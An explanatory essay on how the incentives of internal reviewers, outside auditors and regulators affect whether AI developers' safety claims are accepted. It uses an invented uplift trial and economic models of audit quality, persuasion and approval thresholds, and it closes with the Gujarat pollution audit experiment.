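# How reviewers' incentives shape AI safety claims

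## Who has to accept a safety claim, and the two mistakes they can make

A safety claim is an AI developer's statement that a system, or the developer's own handling of it, keeps a named risk below a stated level. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and sometimes when they decide to continue training one. A claim has little effect until a reviewer agrees to rely on it. A reviewer is any person or body whose agreement the claim needs. Reviewers include people inside the company (internal reviewers), outside evaluators or auditors, and regulators. All of them have budgets, deadlines and reputations to consider, and these can change a verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

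On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

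### One claim and the people who check it

A hypothetical developer has finished a model and wants to publish the claim that "this model gives a novice no meaningful help with a dangerous task". Real claims are similar. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as its example.

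Nobody can check the invented claim until "meaningful" has a number attached. The team that writes the claim therefore defines help as meaningful if it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for the task by at least ten percentage points. In the team's trial, sixty novices work with the model and sixty with only a search engine. Nine people in the model group finish (15%), against six in the search group (10%). The five-point gap is below the threshold, but the groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +17 points. The result is consistent with the model giving no help or with it raising completion by well over ten points.

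The team writes this up as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. In the invented case, the main claim depends on four others, and the argument can fail at any of them: that the stand-in resembles the real task, that the participants resemble the people of concern, that the testers got the model's best performance out of it, and that the model sold will be the one used in the trial. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think AI developers run that risk because they base their cases mostly on tests at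 the moment of deployment and include little about choices made earlier in development.

The internal reviewer reads the safety case first and sees the most evidence. The reviewer can examine raw results, abandoned trials and the version of the model without safeguards, and can talk to the colleague who ran the statistics. But the reviewer's authority is usually much more limited than this access. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets at least some of its information from executives.

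GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a different arrangement. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a "marginal" assessment, roughly an estimate of how much risk the company adds to what is already there. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside review of these reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. In the invented case, the internal reviewer notices that the interval extends to 17 points and recommends a larger trial, but the launch is in two weeks and leadership makes the decision.

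An outside evaluator sees only what the contract allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, who can send the model prompts and read its replies, though a few had more. Developers could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information. Within those limits, the evaluator of the invented claim can re-run the trial, question whether the stand-in task measures the right thing, or set the trial aside and try to extract dangerous help by its own methods. It can't examine an earlier trial that nobody mentions. The evaluator decides its own conclusions but can't hold back the release. The most it can do is reach an unfavourable finding and make it public if the contract permits.

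A regulator sees the file that the developer submits and anything else the law lets it demand. Its legal powers also determine what it can stop. A drug regulator can refuse a product before anyone sells it, and a regulator with that power could keep the invented model off the market until the results of a bigger trial came in. The American federal arrangements of 2026 are much weaker. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme that the White House reviewed with four companies in August, under which they may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A government tester under this scheme is more like an outside evaluator than a licensing authority.

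### What an audit is meant to verify

People use "audit" loosely for all of this, but Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit more strictly. In their definition, a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies whether specific safety or security claims by the developer are true, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A company's internal audit team does not qualify, however much freedom it has from the product teams, because Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficiently independent to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose that governments leave most of the auditing to private bodies, while setting minimum requirements for auditors, accrediting them and punishing negligent work.

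The value of a favourable audit depends on what the auditor had to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor can catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between policy and documentation. At the second level, the auditor spends months, reproduces a sample of the company's internal tests and can detect cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels aim to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately, and very roughly estimated its cost at $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement. They counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by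 METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first examples.

In the invented case, an auditor with the lowest level of access might honestly report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model meaningfully helps novices. This is a weaker claim than the developer's, because it could be true after either a careful search or a hurried one. A developer who quotes it as confirmation that the model gives no help overstates it. If the team ran three trials and reported only the most favorable, the auditor would probably need the next level of access to notice. Even that access might not be enough if the team hid a trial and its records.

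An accurate audit can also be about the wrong system. If the developer connects the model to new tools a week after the trial, the auditor's finding about the tested version remains correct, but customers are using a different one. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor or a reader of the report treats the part that was examined as if it represented the whole.

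### False acceptance and false rejection

A reviewer can make two mistakes. False acceptance means accepting a safety claim that is untrue, as when the evaluator agrees that the model gives novices no meaningful help but it really raises their success by 20 points. The other mistake is false rejection, which means refusing a true safety claim or delaying its acceptance. If the real figure is 2 points and the regulator holds the model for three months to wait for a bigger trial, that is a false rejection, even though the request for the trial was sensible given what the regulator knew.

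Both terms compare a verdict with the truth. Two other terms, "optimistic" and "conservative", compare the developer's wording with the evidence. An optimistic claim states less risk than the evidence supports. "Our trial shows that the model gives no meaningful help" is optimistic, because the trial could not exclude a gap of 17 points. A conservative claim states more risk, or less certainty of safety, than the evidence requires. The developer would be making a conservative claim if it announced that the model must be presumed to raise novices' success by 40 points. The evidence supports a best estimate of five points, with anything up to about 17 still plausible.

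An optimistic claim can turn out to be true. If the real gap is 2 points, the developer overstated what its trial had shown but was still right, and a reviewer who accepted the claim without scrutiny avoided a false acceptance by luck. A run of accepted claims without an accident therefore does not by itself show that a reviewer is good, because the reviewer may have been lucky.

Both mistakes directly affect the public, who are harmed if a reviewer accepts a false claim and lose a useful product if a reviewer rejects a true one. The consequences for the reviewer are different, and depend on who finds out about the mistake, when, and whom they blame.

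False acceptances come to light slowly, if at all. Somebody has to attempt the dangerous task with the model's help, investigators have to discover that help, and then someone has to check who accepted the safety claim. That may take years. Even then, people can blame the criminal, the developer, the evaluator or the regulator, and the evaluator may well escape blame. In financial auditing, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases of misrepresented company accounts and found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged the auditor who signed off on them in 93, or 17%. They add that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case, so it is hard to say whether 17% is too low. AI evaluation has no comparable enforcement record, so the figure is only a reason to doubt that evaluators would automatically be blamed for false acceptances.

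When a reviewer rejects a safety claim, by contrast, the developer knows immediately that its launch has slipped and what the delay will cost. Most of the people who would have benefited from the model never learn that they missed anything. It is also hard to show later that the rejection was a mistake, because an unreleased model builds up no record of safe use. So reviewers face the developer's displeasure whenever they reject a claim, even when they are right to reject it.

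The consequences of these mistakes push different reviewers in different directions. An evaluator that hopes to work for the developer again suffers immediately if it refuses a claim, but late or never if it accepts a false one. This gives it a reason to accept, especially if the developer is paying for the evaluation. A regulator may face the reverse, because it is publicly blamed after a disaster, while people don't complain about losing a benefit they never knew of. Either reviewer's acceptance threshold, the lowest probability that a claim is true at which it will accept the claim, may therefore be some way from the one that would serve the public.

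### Discovering a fault and reporting it

Accounting research has a compact way to separate what a reviewer can do from what a reviewer is willing to do. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. More exactly, it is that probability as the market assesses it, since the people who rely on an audit can seldom observe the auditor at work. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

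quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose 100 developers submit claims like the invented one, and every claim contains a serious fault. Evaluator A is very skilled but rather timid. It discovers 80 of the faults and reports half of those, so its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Evaluator B is less skilled but hard to intimidate. It discovers 50 faults and reports 80% of them, so its quality is also 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each reports 40 faults and lets 60 through, so an outsider cannot tell the two apart.

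A and B stay silent for mostly different reasons. Of A's 60 silent cases, 40 are faults that A knew about and 20 are faults that it missed. For B, 10 were known and 50 were missed. Better tools and fuller access that let A discover every fault would raise its quality only from 0.4 to 0.5, while removing whatever keeps it quiet would raise it to 0.8. For B, discovering every fault would raise quality to 0.8 and removing whatever keeps it quiet would raise it only to 0.5, so money spent on making B more willing to report faults would mostly be wasted.

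The formula has two limits that matter for AI. First, it counts only missed faults, so it covers false acceptance but not false rejection. An evaluator that reported a serious fault in every claim, true or false, would score a perfect 1.0. Second, its two factors are less separate in practice than the formula implies. A reviewer who would rather not report bad news can avoid finding any by testing for a shorter time or agreeing to a narrower scope. Brundage and colleagues mention this pressure inside AI companies, where safety teams may have to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An observer would record the result as a failure to discover faults, even though an incentive caused it.

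### Telling incentives from other causes

There is an incentive effect when changing a reviewer's pay, dependence, deadline, liability or exposure to blame would change its verdict on the same claim. Several other causes produce the same bad verdicts.

Incompetence is the most common alternative explanation. An evaluator that doesn't know how to draw out a model's full abilities will miss dangerous ones, whoever is paying. In tests for dangerous abilities, this lack of skill looks just like leniency, because the errors don't fall randomly on both sides. A weak tester finds nothing, and finding nothing supports the developer's claim.

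Reviewers can also disagree in good faith. Two evaluators might accept every number in the invented trial and differ over whether a possible 17 points is tolerable. Financial auditing has a similar ongoing dispute over the auditors' own work. The chair of the US audit regulator, whose inspectors found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, called that rate "unacceptably high". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, examined how often auditors' opinions were right and judged their accuracy extraordinarily high; the market value lost around disclosures of material misstatements came to about 0.025% of the average annual total. Both judgments can be correct, since an auditor may do too little work and still sign accurate accounts. Later corrections to company accounts provide some evidence for that debate, but AI evaluators have hardly any such record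 yet.

A bribed reviewer knows that a safety claim is false and endorses it in exchange for something. Incentives can also influence a reviewer who has made no such deal and is acting in good faith. For example, an evaluator who hopes for another contract may sincerely find the developer's reading of an ambiguous trial persuasive. Capture affects a whole institution, usually a regulator, which over years comes to treat the industry's interests as its own. Ordinary incentives, such as the prospect of a job in the industry, can contribute to capture, but an official in a captured institution may favour a developer even if they gain nothing from the decision.

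An incentive affects reviewers' verdicts if the verdicts change when only the incentive does. A researcher can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same file and varying who pays them, or by finding a rule change that altered the payment but not the work. A single verdict is much harder to interpret. The evaluator who accepts the invented claim after two weeks may be unskilled, honestly persuaded or worried about next year's contract, and could write the same report in each case.

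## How the standard for acceptance shapes the claims that are made

An evaluator who accepts the invented claim about novices has judged it likely enough to be true, perhaps without ever putting a number on "enough". That number depends on what each mistake would cost the evaluator. Call the reviewer's loss from a false acceptance A and its loss from a false rejection R, and let p be the probability, in the reviewer's own estimate, that the claim is true. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × A on average. Refusing is a mistake with probability p and costs p × R on average. Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × A is no larger than p × R, which rearranges to:

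accept when p ≥ A / (A + R)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses the same quantity in a model of drug approval and calls it the "myopic cutoff". This is the belief at which an evaluator who must decide immediately is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

Suppose an evaluator would lose 2 units from accepting a false claim (embarrassment if someone traces the error back to it years later) and 3 units from rejecting a true one (an annoyed client and perhaps no second contract). To minimize its expected loss, it will accept any claim whose probability of being true is above 2/5, or 0.4, including some that it thinks are probably false. If the public would lose 9 units from a false acceptance and 1 from a false rejection, its threshold is 0.9. For a claim with even odds of being true, the public's expected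 loss is 4.5 from acceptance and 0.5 from rejection, while the evaluator's is 1 from acceptance and 1.5 from rejection. The evaluator therefore accepts a claim that the public would want it to reject, without misreading any evidence.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to R. This evaluator would reach the public's threshold if its loss from false acceptance rose from 2 to 27, or if its loss from false rejection fell from 3 to about 0.22. A reviewer can also be too strict. A regulator that loses 99 from a false acceptance and 1 from a false rejection has a threshold of 0.99, so it refuses a claim that is 95% likely to be true, even though the public loses 0.95 on average from refusal and only 0.45 from acceptance.

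### When the developer designs the test

The formula treats p as given, but the developer influences p by choosing which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculated how much someone can gain from that choice alone, without lying about the result. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts at 50% or more. The investigation that maximizes convictions produces them 60% of the time. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still has no reason to acquit when the result points to guilt.

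The same reasoning applies to safety claims. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 are safe. Everyone knows this proportion, but nobody, including the developers, knows which models are safe. A reviewer who requires at least a 0.4 probability of safety rejects an untested model, because its probability of being safe is only 0.3. If the developers use a perfect test, the 300 safe models pass and the reviewer accepts 30% of the total.

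Developers can get more models accepted by using a worse test. Suppose every safe model passes the test, and the developers loosen it so that some unsafe models pass too. Each unsafe model that passes makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, but the reviewer will keep accepting passes as long as at least 40% of them come from safe models. All 300 safe models pass, so up to 450 unsafe models can pass as well, for a total of 750. The reviewer then accepts 75% of all models, including 64% of the unsafe ones. If the threshold is 90% instead, only 33 unsafe models can pass, and the reviewer accepts a third of all models.

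In general, if the reviewer starts with belief q and has a higher threshold t, the developer can win acceptance with probability q/t. The table shows the results per 1,000 models, assuming the public loses 9 from each false acceptance and 1 from each false rejection.

| Reviewer's rule | Models accepted | Unsafe models accepted, out of 700 | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 300 |
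| Accept at p ≥ 0.4 | 750 | 450 (64%) | 4,050 |
| Accept at p ≥ 0.9 | 333 | 33 (5%) | 300 |
| Accept only if certain | 300 | 0 | 0 |

In both middle rows, an accepted claim only just meets the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that if the reviewer strictly preferred to accept after a pass, the developer could loosen the test slightly and win more acceptances. As a result, even a reviewer with the same threshold as the public leaves it no better off than a reviewer who refuses everything, since the loss is 300 in both cases. The test does contain useful information, but the developer has designed it to get all of the benefit.

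A reviewer who starts out optimistic may get no information. If half of all models were safe, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.4 would accept them untested, and a developer would gain nothing by running a test that might change the reviewer's mind.

A developer can easily make a crude version of the test that lets through 64% of unsafe models. If the test makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities, it will pass nearly all safe models and many unsafe ones. Henry and Ottaviani also show that the developer doesn't need to design a precise test. In their model, the developer does research bit by bit, everyone sees the results, and it can apply for approval at any time. It continues until the evidence reaches the reviewer's threshold and then applies. If research costs almost nothing and nobody is in a hurry, a belief in the product's safety that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.4 three times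 out of four and otherwise falls to zero, exactly as with the designed test. If research is expensive, the developer abandons unpromising products earlier, including some safe ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't gain more from any other form of communication, so a reviewer who understands the test and reasons correctly about it accepts at most 75% of the time. A reviewer who mistakes a weak test for a strong one may accept more often.

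The example also assumes that whoever runs the test reports the result honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption. In its model, there is some chance that the body issuing the report publishes whatever the sender wants, and the reader can't tell whether this has happened. Suppose that a compromised tester passes every model. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.9 can tolerate only 33 passes among the 700 unsafe models, so once the chance of a compromised tester exceeds about 5%, no favourable report can persuade it. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.4 will accept favourable reports until that chance reaches 64%. A demanding reviewer therefore has much more reason than a lenient one to care who ran the test.

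### Whether an unsafe developer applies at all

The developers in that example knew no more than the reviewer. Real developers often know more, and a developer that believes its model is unsafe has to decide whether to apply anyway. Suppose an application costs 10, acceptance is worth 1,000, and the reviewer's test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. The developer expects a net gain of 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40, so it applies.

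*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that knows its drug doesn't work but has a 5% chance of getting it approved. If a trial cost $10 million and approval were worth only $100 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and wouldn't apply. The paper also shows that most approved drugs can be useless even with a 5% error rate. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, all the companies apply, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, then 56% of the approved drugs are useless.

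The false-pass rate must be lower than the cost of applying divided by the reward to deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe. In this example, the limit is 10/1,000, or 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, such a developer expects to lose 5 by applying. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived this rule for regulators, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits him with introducing this kind of test. The regulator sets the error rate to deter bad proposals rather than to learn as much as possible from the data, which is an unusual purpose for a significance test.

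In the trial of the invented safety claim, with sixty novices in each group, a rule strict enough to keep out a dangerous model would also reject a harmless one most of the time. If the reviewer accepts any measured gap between the groups under ten percentage points, a model that really raises success from 10% to 30% would pass about 6% of the time. Its developer would expect a net gain of 60 − 10 = 50 and would apply. A harmless model that raises success by only two points would pass about 90% of the time. If the reviewer instead accepts only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies below ten points, the dangerous model would pass well under 1% of the time and its developer would not apply. The harmless model would pass only about 30% of the time, but its developer would still have good reason to apply, and to pay for a bigger trial. The invented result, a gap of five points with an interval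 reaching 17, passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

How low the false approval rate must be to deter bluffing depends on the industry. The high cost of drug trials helps the regulator. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates that final-stage trials cost $119.2 million on average and that approval is worth $802 million, so a rate below 14.9% would deter bluffing. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the rate would have to be below 2.7%. Bates and colleagues assume that trials cost $50 million, because a bluffing company would choose cheaper ones. They find that requiring two successful trials deters bluffers unless the drug is worth about $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, a company with a placebo and a possible $10 billion profit expects to gain $444 million by applying.

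AI evaluations are much cheaper relative to what is at stake. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs up to $600,000. At that price, deterring unsafe developers from applying when a launch is worth $1 billion requires a false-pass rate below 0.06%, which a few weeks of testing seems unlikely to achieve. A reviewer could instead make failure expensive. In the example with a 5% false-pass rate, suppose the reviewer publishes every failed application and this costs the developer another 50. An unsafe developer now expects to lose 7.5 (50 − 10 − 0.95 × 50 = −7.5) and does not apply, while a safe one with an 80% chance of passing still expects to gain 780.

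Deterrence also works less well on developers who are unsure whether their models are safe. Take the strict test that passes 0.5% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. A developer that thinks its model has a 1% chance of being safe expects 8 from the possibility that it is safe and about 5 from the possibility that it is unsafe but passes by luck. The total of about 13 exceeds the cost of 10, so the developer applies. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe is still only about 62%. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) proves that his rule protects the regulator from uncertain applicants under certain conditions. Two of these are that pass rates fall steeply as products get worse and that the applicant's reward doesn't grow faster and faster with quality. He gives an example in which the second condition fails and an applicant with a 90% chance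 of having a bad product still applies, which leaves the regulator worse off. That condition may also fail for AI if the best model on the market takes most of the revenue.

An applicant's attitude to risk also matters. Bates and colleagues point out that if a rule deters a bluffer who cares only about average profit, it also deters a more cautious one, but it may put off some cautious applicants with good products too. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists later work that studies cautious applicants and mixed groups in more detail.

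### Products just below the standard

A high standard is best at removing the worst applications. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two public experiments, and after each result it can submit the product, continue or withdraw. Firms with the worst prospects give up. But a firm whose product is slightly below the standard can often behave just like one whose product is slightly above it, so the regulator can't tell them apart. The average quality of approved products is then often exactly the minimum the regulator would accept. This resembles the result for the designed test, although here the firm has private information and can't choose how informative each experiment is.

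Carpenter and Ting also give a rough idea of how few candidate drugs a regulator sees. Of 16,723 drugs that reached human trials and had reliable records, companies submitted 2,789 (16.7%) to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rest were abandoned or unresolved. This share doesn't measure deterrence, since companies also drop drugs that fail in trials, but it means that a regulator's record of good and bad approvals covers only a heavily selected group of drugs.

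Their model makes a less obvious prediction about big, experienced firms, which can experiment cheaply. As such a firm gets bigger, the model predicts more bad approvals if it submits early and fewer if it submits after long development. They tested this on FDA approvals, counting one as probably bad if the drug later needed serious new warnings or if another rich country withdrew it. Among large firms with long development times, a typical increase in experience was associated with a fall of 9 percentage points in foreign withdrawals. The evidence for the prediction about early submissions is much weaker, because the clearest result comes from only 18 drugs and disappears when the definition of "early" is loosened. The FDA data therefore fit part of the theory, but they don't show directly that any firm withheld a drug because of the standard.

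### What these models predict about safety claims

If developers respond to the threshold, results should cluster just on the acceptable side of it, as when pollution readings bunch just below a legal limit. A reviewer of AI safety cases might see many that barely meet the required confidence and few that comfortably exceed it. This pattern wouldn't prove that anyone had gamed a test, because it would also appear if developers added safeguards until their models passed and then stopped. To distinguish the two, a reviewer could repeat the test with a different method. Real improvements should carry over to the new method better than results that depended on the choice of test.

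Claims should also get narrower as the threshold rises. The safety case in the invented example depends on four supporting claims. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is just enough for a reviewer with a threshold of 40%. For a stricter reviewer, the developer can limit the claim to this version of the model, these participants and this stand-in task. The case then depends only on the claim that the testers drew out the model's best performance, so its probability rises to 80% without any new evidence. The narrower claim is honest, but it no longer covers the risk that made people want a review.

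A strict standard can also make a conservative claim more attractive. Suppose the developer can submit only one claim. Claiming that its model gives no meaningful help is worth 1,000 if the reviewer accepts it. Treating the model as dangerous and selling it with costly restrictions is worth 600, and the reviewer is certain to accept that. With the designed test and a threshold of 0.4, the bolder claim is worth 750 on average, so the developer makes it. At a threshold of 0.9, it is worth only 333, so the developer chooses the restrictions. A reviewer who saw only the conservative claim might conclude that the developer was unusually cautious, even though it chose that claim for its higher expected value.

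Developers will probably prefer tests they expect to pass, and repeat tests when repetition is cheap. Tetenov argues that repetition is harmless if each attempt costs the full amount, because a gamble that loses money on average still does so when repeated. That condition roughly holds for large drug trials, but much less so for automated tests of AI models. Suppose the first run costs 10, further runs are free, and each run independently has a 0.5% chance of passing an unsafe model. Ten runs give a 4.9% chance of at least one pass, and the developer that would have stayed away now expects to gain about 39. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a general version of this conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. They find that the regulator should tighten the standard for each hypothesis if the cost of research is the same however many are tested, but that no correction is necessary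 if the cost rises in proportion to their number.

The last prediction is the hardest to check because it concerns applications that developers never submit. If a strict standard works, developers with unsafe models withdraw them, restrict them or don't apply, and the reviewer sees mostly good applications. An outsider might then conclude that the standard was unnecessary. Tetenov writes that once some deterrent is in place, the distribution of deterred proposals is "completely hidden from the regulator". A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is lenient or effective.

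### Whether the reviewer can keep to its standard

Tetenov's rule requires the reviewer to announce its standard first and then keep to it, which is hard to do. If the strict test works and only developers with safe models apply, the reviewer can infer that a model is safe from the fact that its developer applied. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses this kind of inference to help set statistical standards. But the same inference gives the reviewer good reason to accept a model that narrowly fails the test. Once developers expect such exceptions, those with unsafe models apply as well, and the inference no longer holds. The reviewer therefore has to refuse some models that it believes are safe so that developers with unsafe models continue to stay away.

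The bottom row of the earlier table depends on the same kind of commitment. If a reviewer will accept only certainty, the developer provides a perfect test, because the reviewer will accept nothing less. But if the developer instead presents evidence that makes safety 95% likely, a reviewer whose losses match the public's would rather accept than refuse, so a developer that foresees this will never provide the perfect test.

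Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the developer can apply only once and the reviewer must accept or refuse on the spot, so the developer only needs to reach the myopic cutoff. In the second, the reviewer can keep asking for more evidence. Because the developer pays for the research, the reviewer asks for more than the cutoff, and the developer responds by giving up sooner on unpromising products. In the third, the reviewer commits to a standard in advance. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment eliminates both kinds of mistake. If research is costly, the reviewer does best to commit to a somewhat lower standard than it would insist on without commitment, because this keeps the developer from giving up too early.

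This seems to contradict Tetenov, for whom commitment lets a regulator be stricter, but the two models address different problems. Tetenov's applicants already know how good their proposals are, and the danger is that too many bad ones are submitted. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the developer starts out knowing no more than the reviewer, and the danger is too little research. An AI developer is probably somewhere in between, since it knows a lot about its model before any formal review but can still be surprised by a serious attempt to draw out dangerous abilities. How strict a reviewer should be therefore depends partly on how much developers already know, which reviewers can seldom observe.

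Henry and Ottaviani cite the FDA since 1962 as a reviewer that can commit to a standard before research starts. Many AI reviewers have less power to do this. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, company leadership could reject the internal advisory group's recommendations, so a strict standard announced by that group would have deterred nobody unless leadership also kept to it. The internal reviewer of the invented claim, with a launch in two weeks, is in nearly the same position as a reviewer who receives a single application and decides on the spot. In that arrangement, the developer only has to produce evidence just good enough for the reviewer.

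### When silence counts as bad news

So far the developer has chosen its tests but hasn't hidden their results. According to a classic argument, hiding them is pointless. Kamenica and Gentzkow trace the setting, in which the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose that every developer has measured how much its model raises novices' success, and that the results 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points are equally common. A developer can publish its result, which anyone can check, or say nothing. If the reviewer assumed that silent developers had the average result of 10, developers with 0 or 5 would gain by publishing. The remaining results average 15, so developers with 10 publish too. The average then rises to 17.5, so developers with 15 publish. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling,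 only developers with the worst result stay silent, and the reviewer correctly assumes that a silent developer's result is 20.

The argument fails if some developers have nothing to publish. Suppose half have run no trial, and the reviewer can't tell which. Their untested models average 10 points, like models in general. If developers with results of 15 or 20 also stay silent, the average for all silent developers is about 12 points, so the reviewer is right to be somewhat suspicious of silence. Developers with results of 10 or less still publish, but those with 15 or 20 do better by staying silent, so the worst results remain hidden.

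The reviewer therefore most needs to know which tests took place. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a developer that may conceal results does no better than one that must report them, if its statements are verifiable and the reviewer knows which test it chose. Henry and Ottaviani find the same for research done in stages, if the reviewer can see how long it lasted. Major medical journals apply a version of this condition by considering a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, which makes a missing result noticeable.

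An outside evaluator can't fault an AI developer for leaving out an earlier trial that the evaluator doesn't know about. A register of trials would help, even without results. It would work best for large studies with human participants, which are few and easy to define. Developers can run automated tests continually during training, and it would be hard to say which runs should count as trials.

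Unravelling also requires a reviewer whose opinion matters to the developer. If a reviewer takes silence as a sign of the worst possible result but can't delay the launch or publish its suspicion, the developer loses little by saying nothing.

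## Auditors chosen and paid by the firm they check

A developer that has to publish every test result can still decide who runs the tests. In most auditing markets, the client picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market where the audited company doesn't hire its auditor directly. AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, and some pay them.

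The fear of losing a client can lower an auditor's acceptance threshold a lot. Suppose an auditor loses 9 by accepting a false claim and 1 by refusing a true one, so it accepts only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. Now suppose every refusal also loses it 6 in fees. It still loses 9 by accepting a false claim, but it now loses 7 by refusing a true one and 6 by refusing a false one, so its threshold falls to 30%.

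### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how real auditors respond to such losses comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can ban auditors that file false reports, and it can close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity.

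In practice nobody trusted the reports, including the auditors. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the plants at random and ran the new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then did "back-checks", unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings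 with the same methods and at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges back-checked a sample of the other plants, without warning the auditors beforehand, to find out what auditors did under the old system.

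| | Plant hires its own auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: excess of audits over back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

The back-checks show that most of this bunching below the limit came from false reports rather than from plants that had cleaned up just enough to comply. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

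Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself to test whether better auditors had simply joined the new system. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. These firms could clearly measure pollution accurately, so in terms of DeAngelo's formula, they needed a reason to discover and report faults much more than they needed extra skill.

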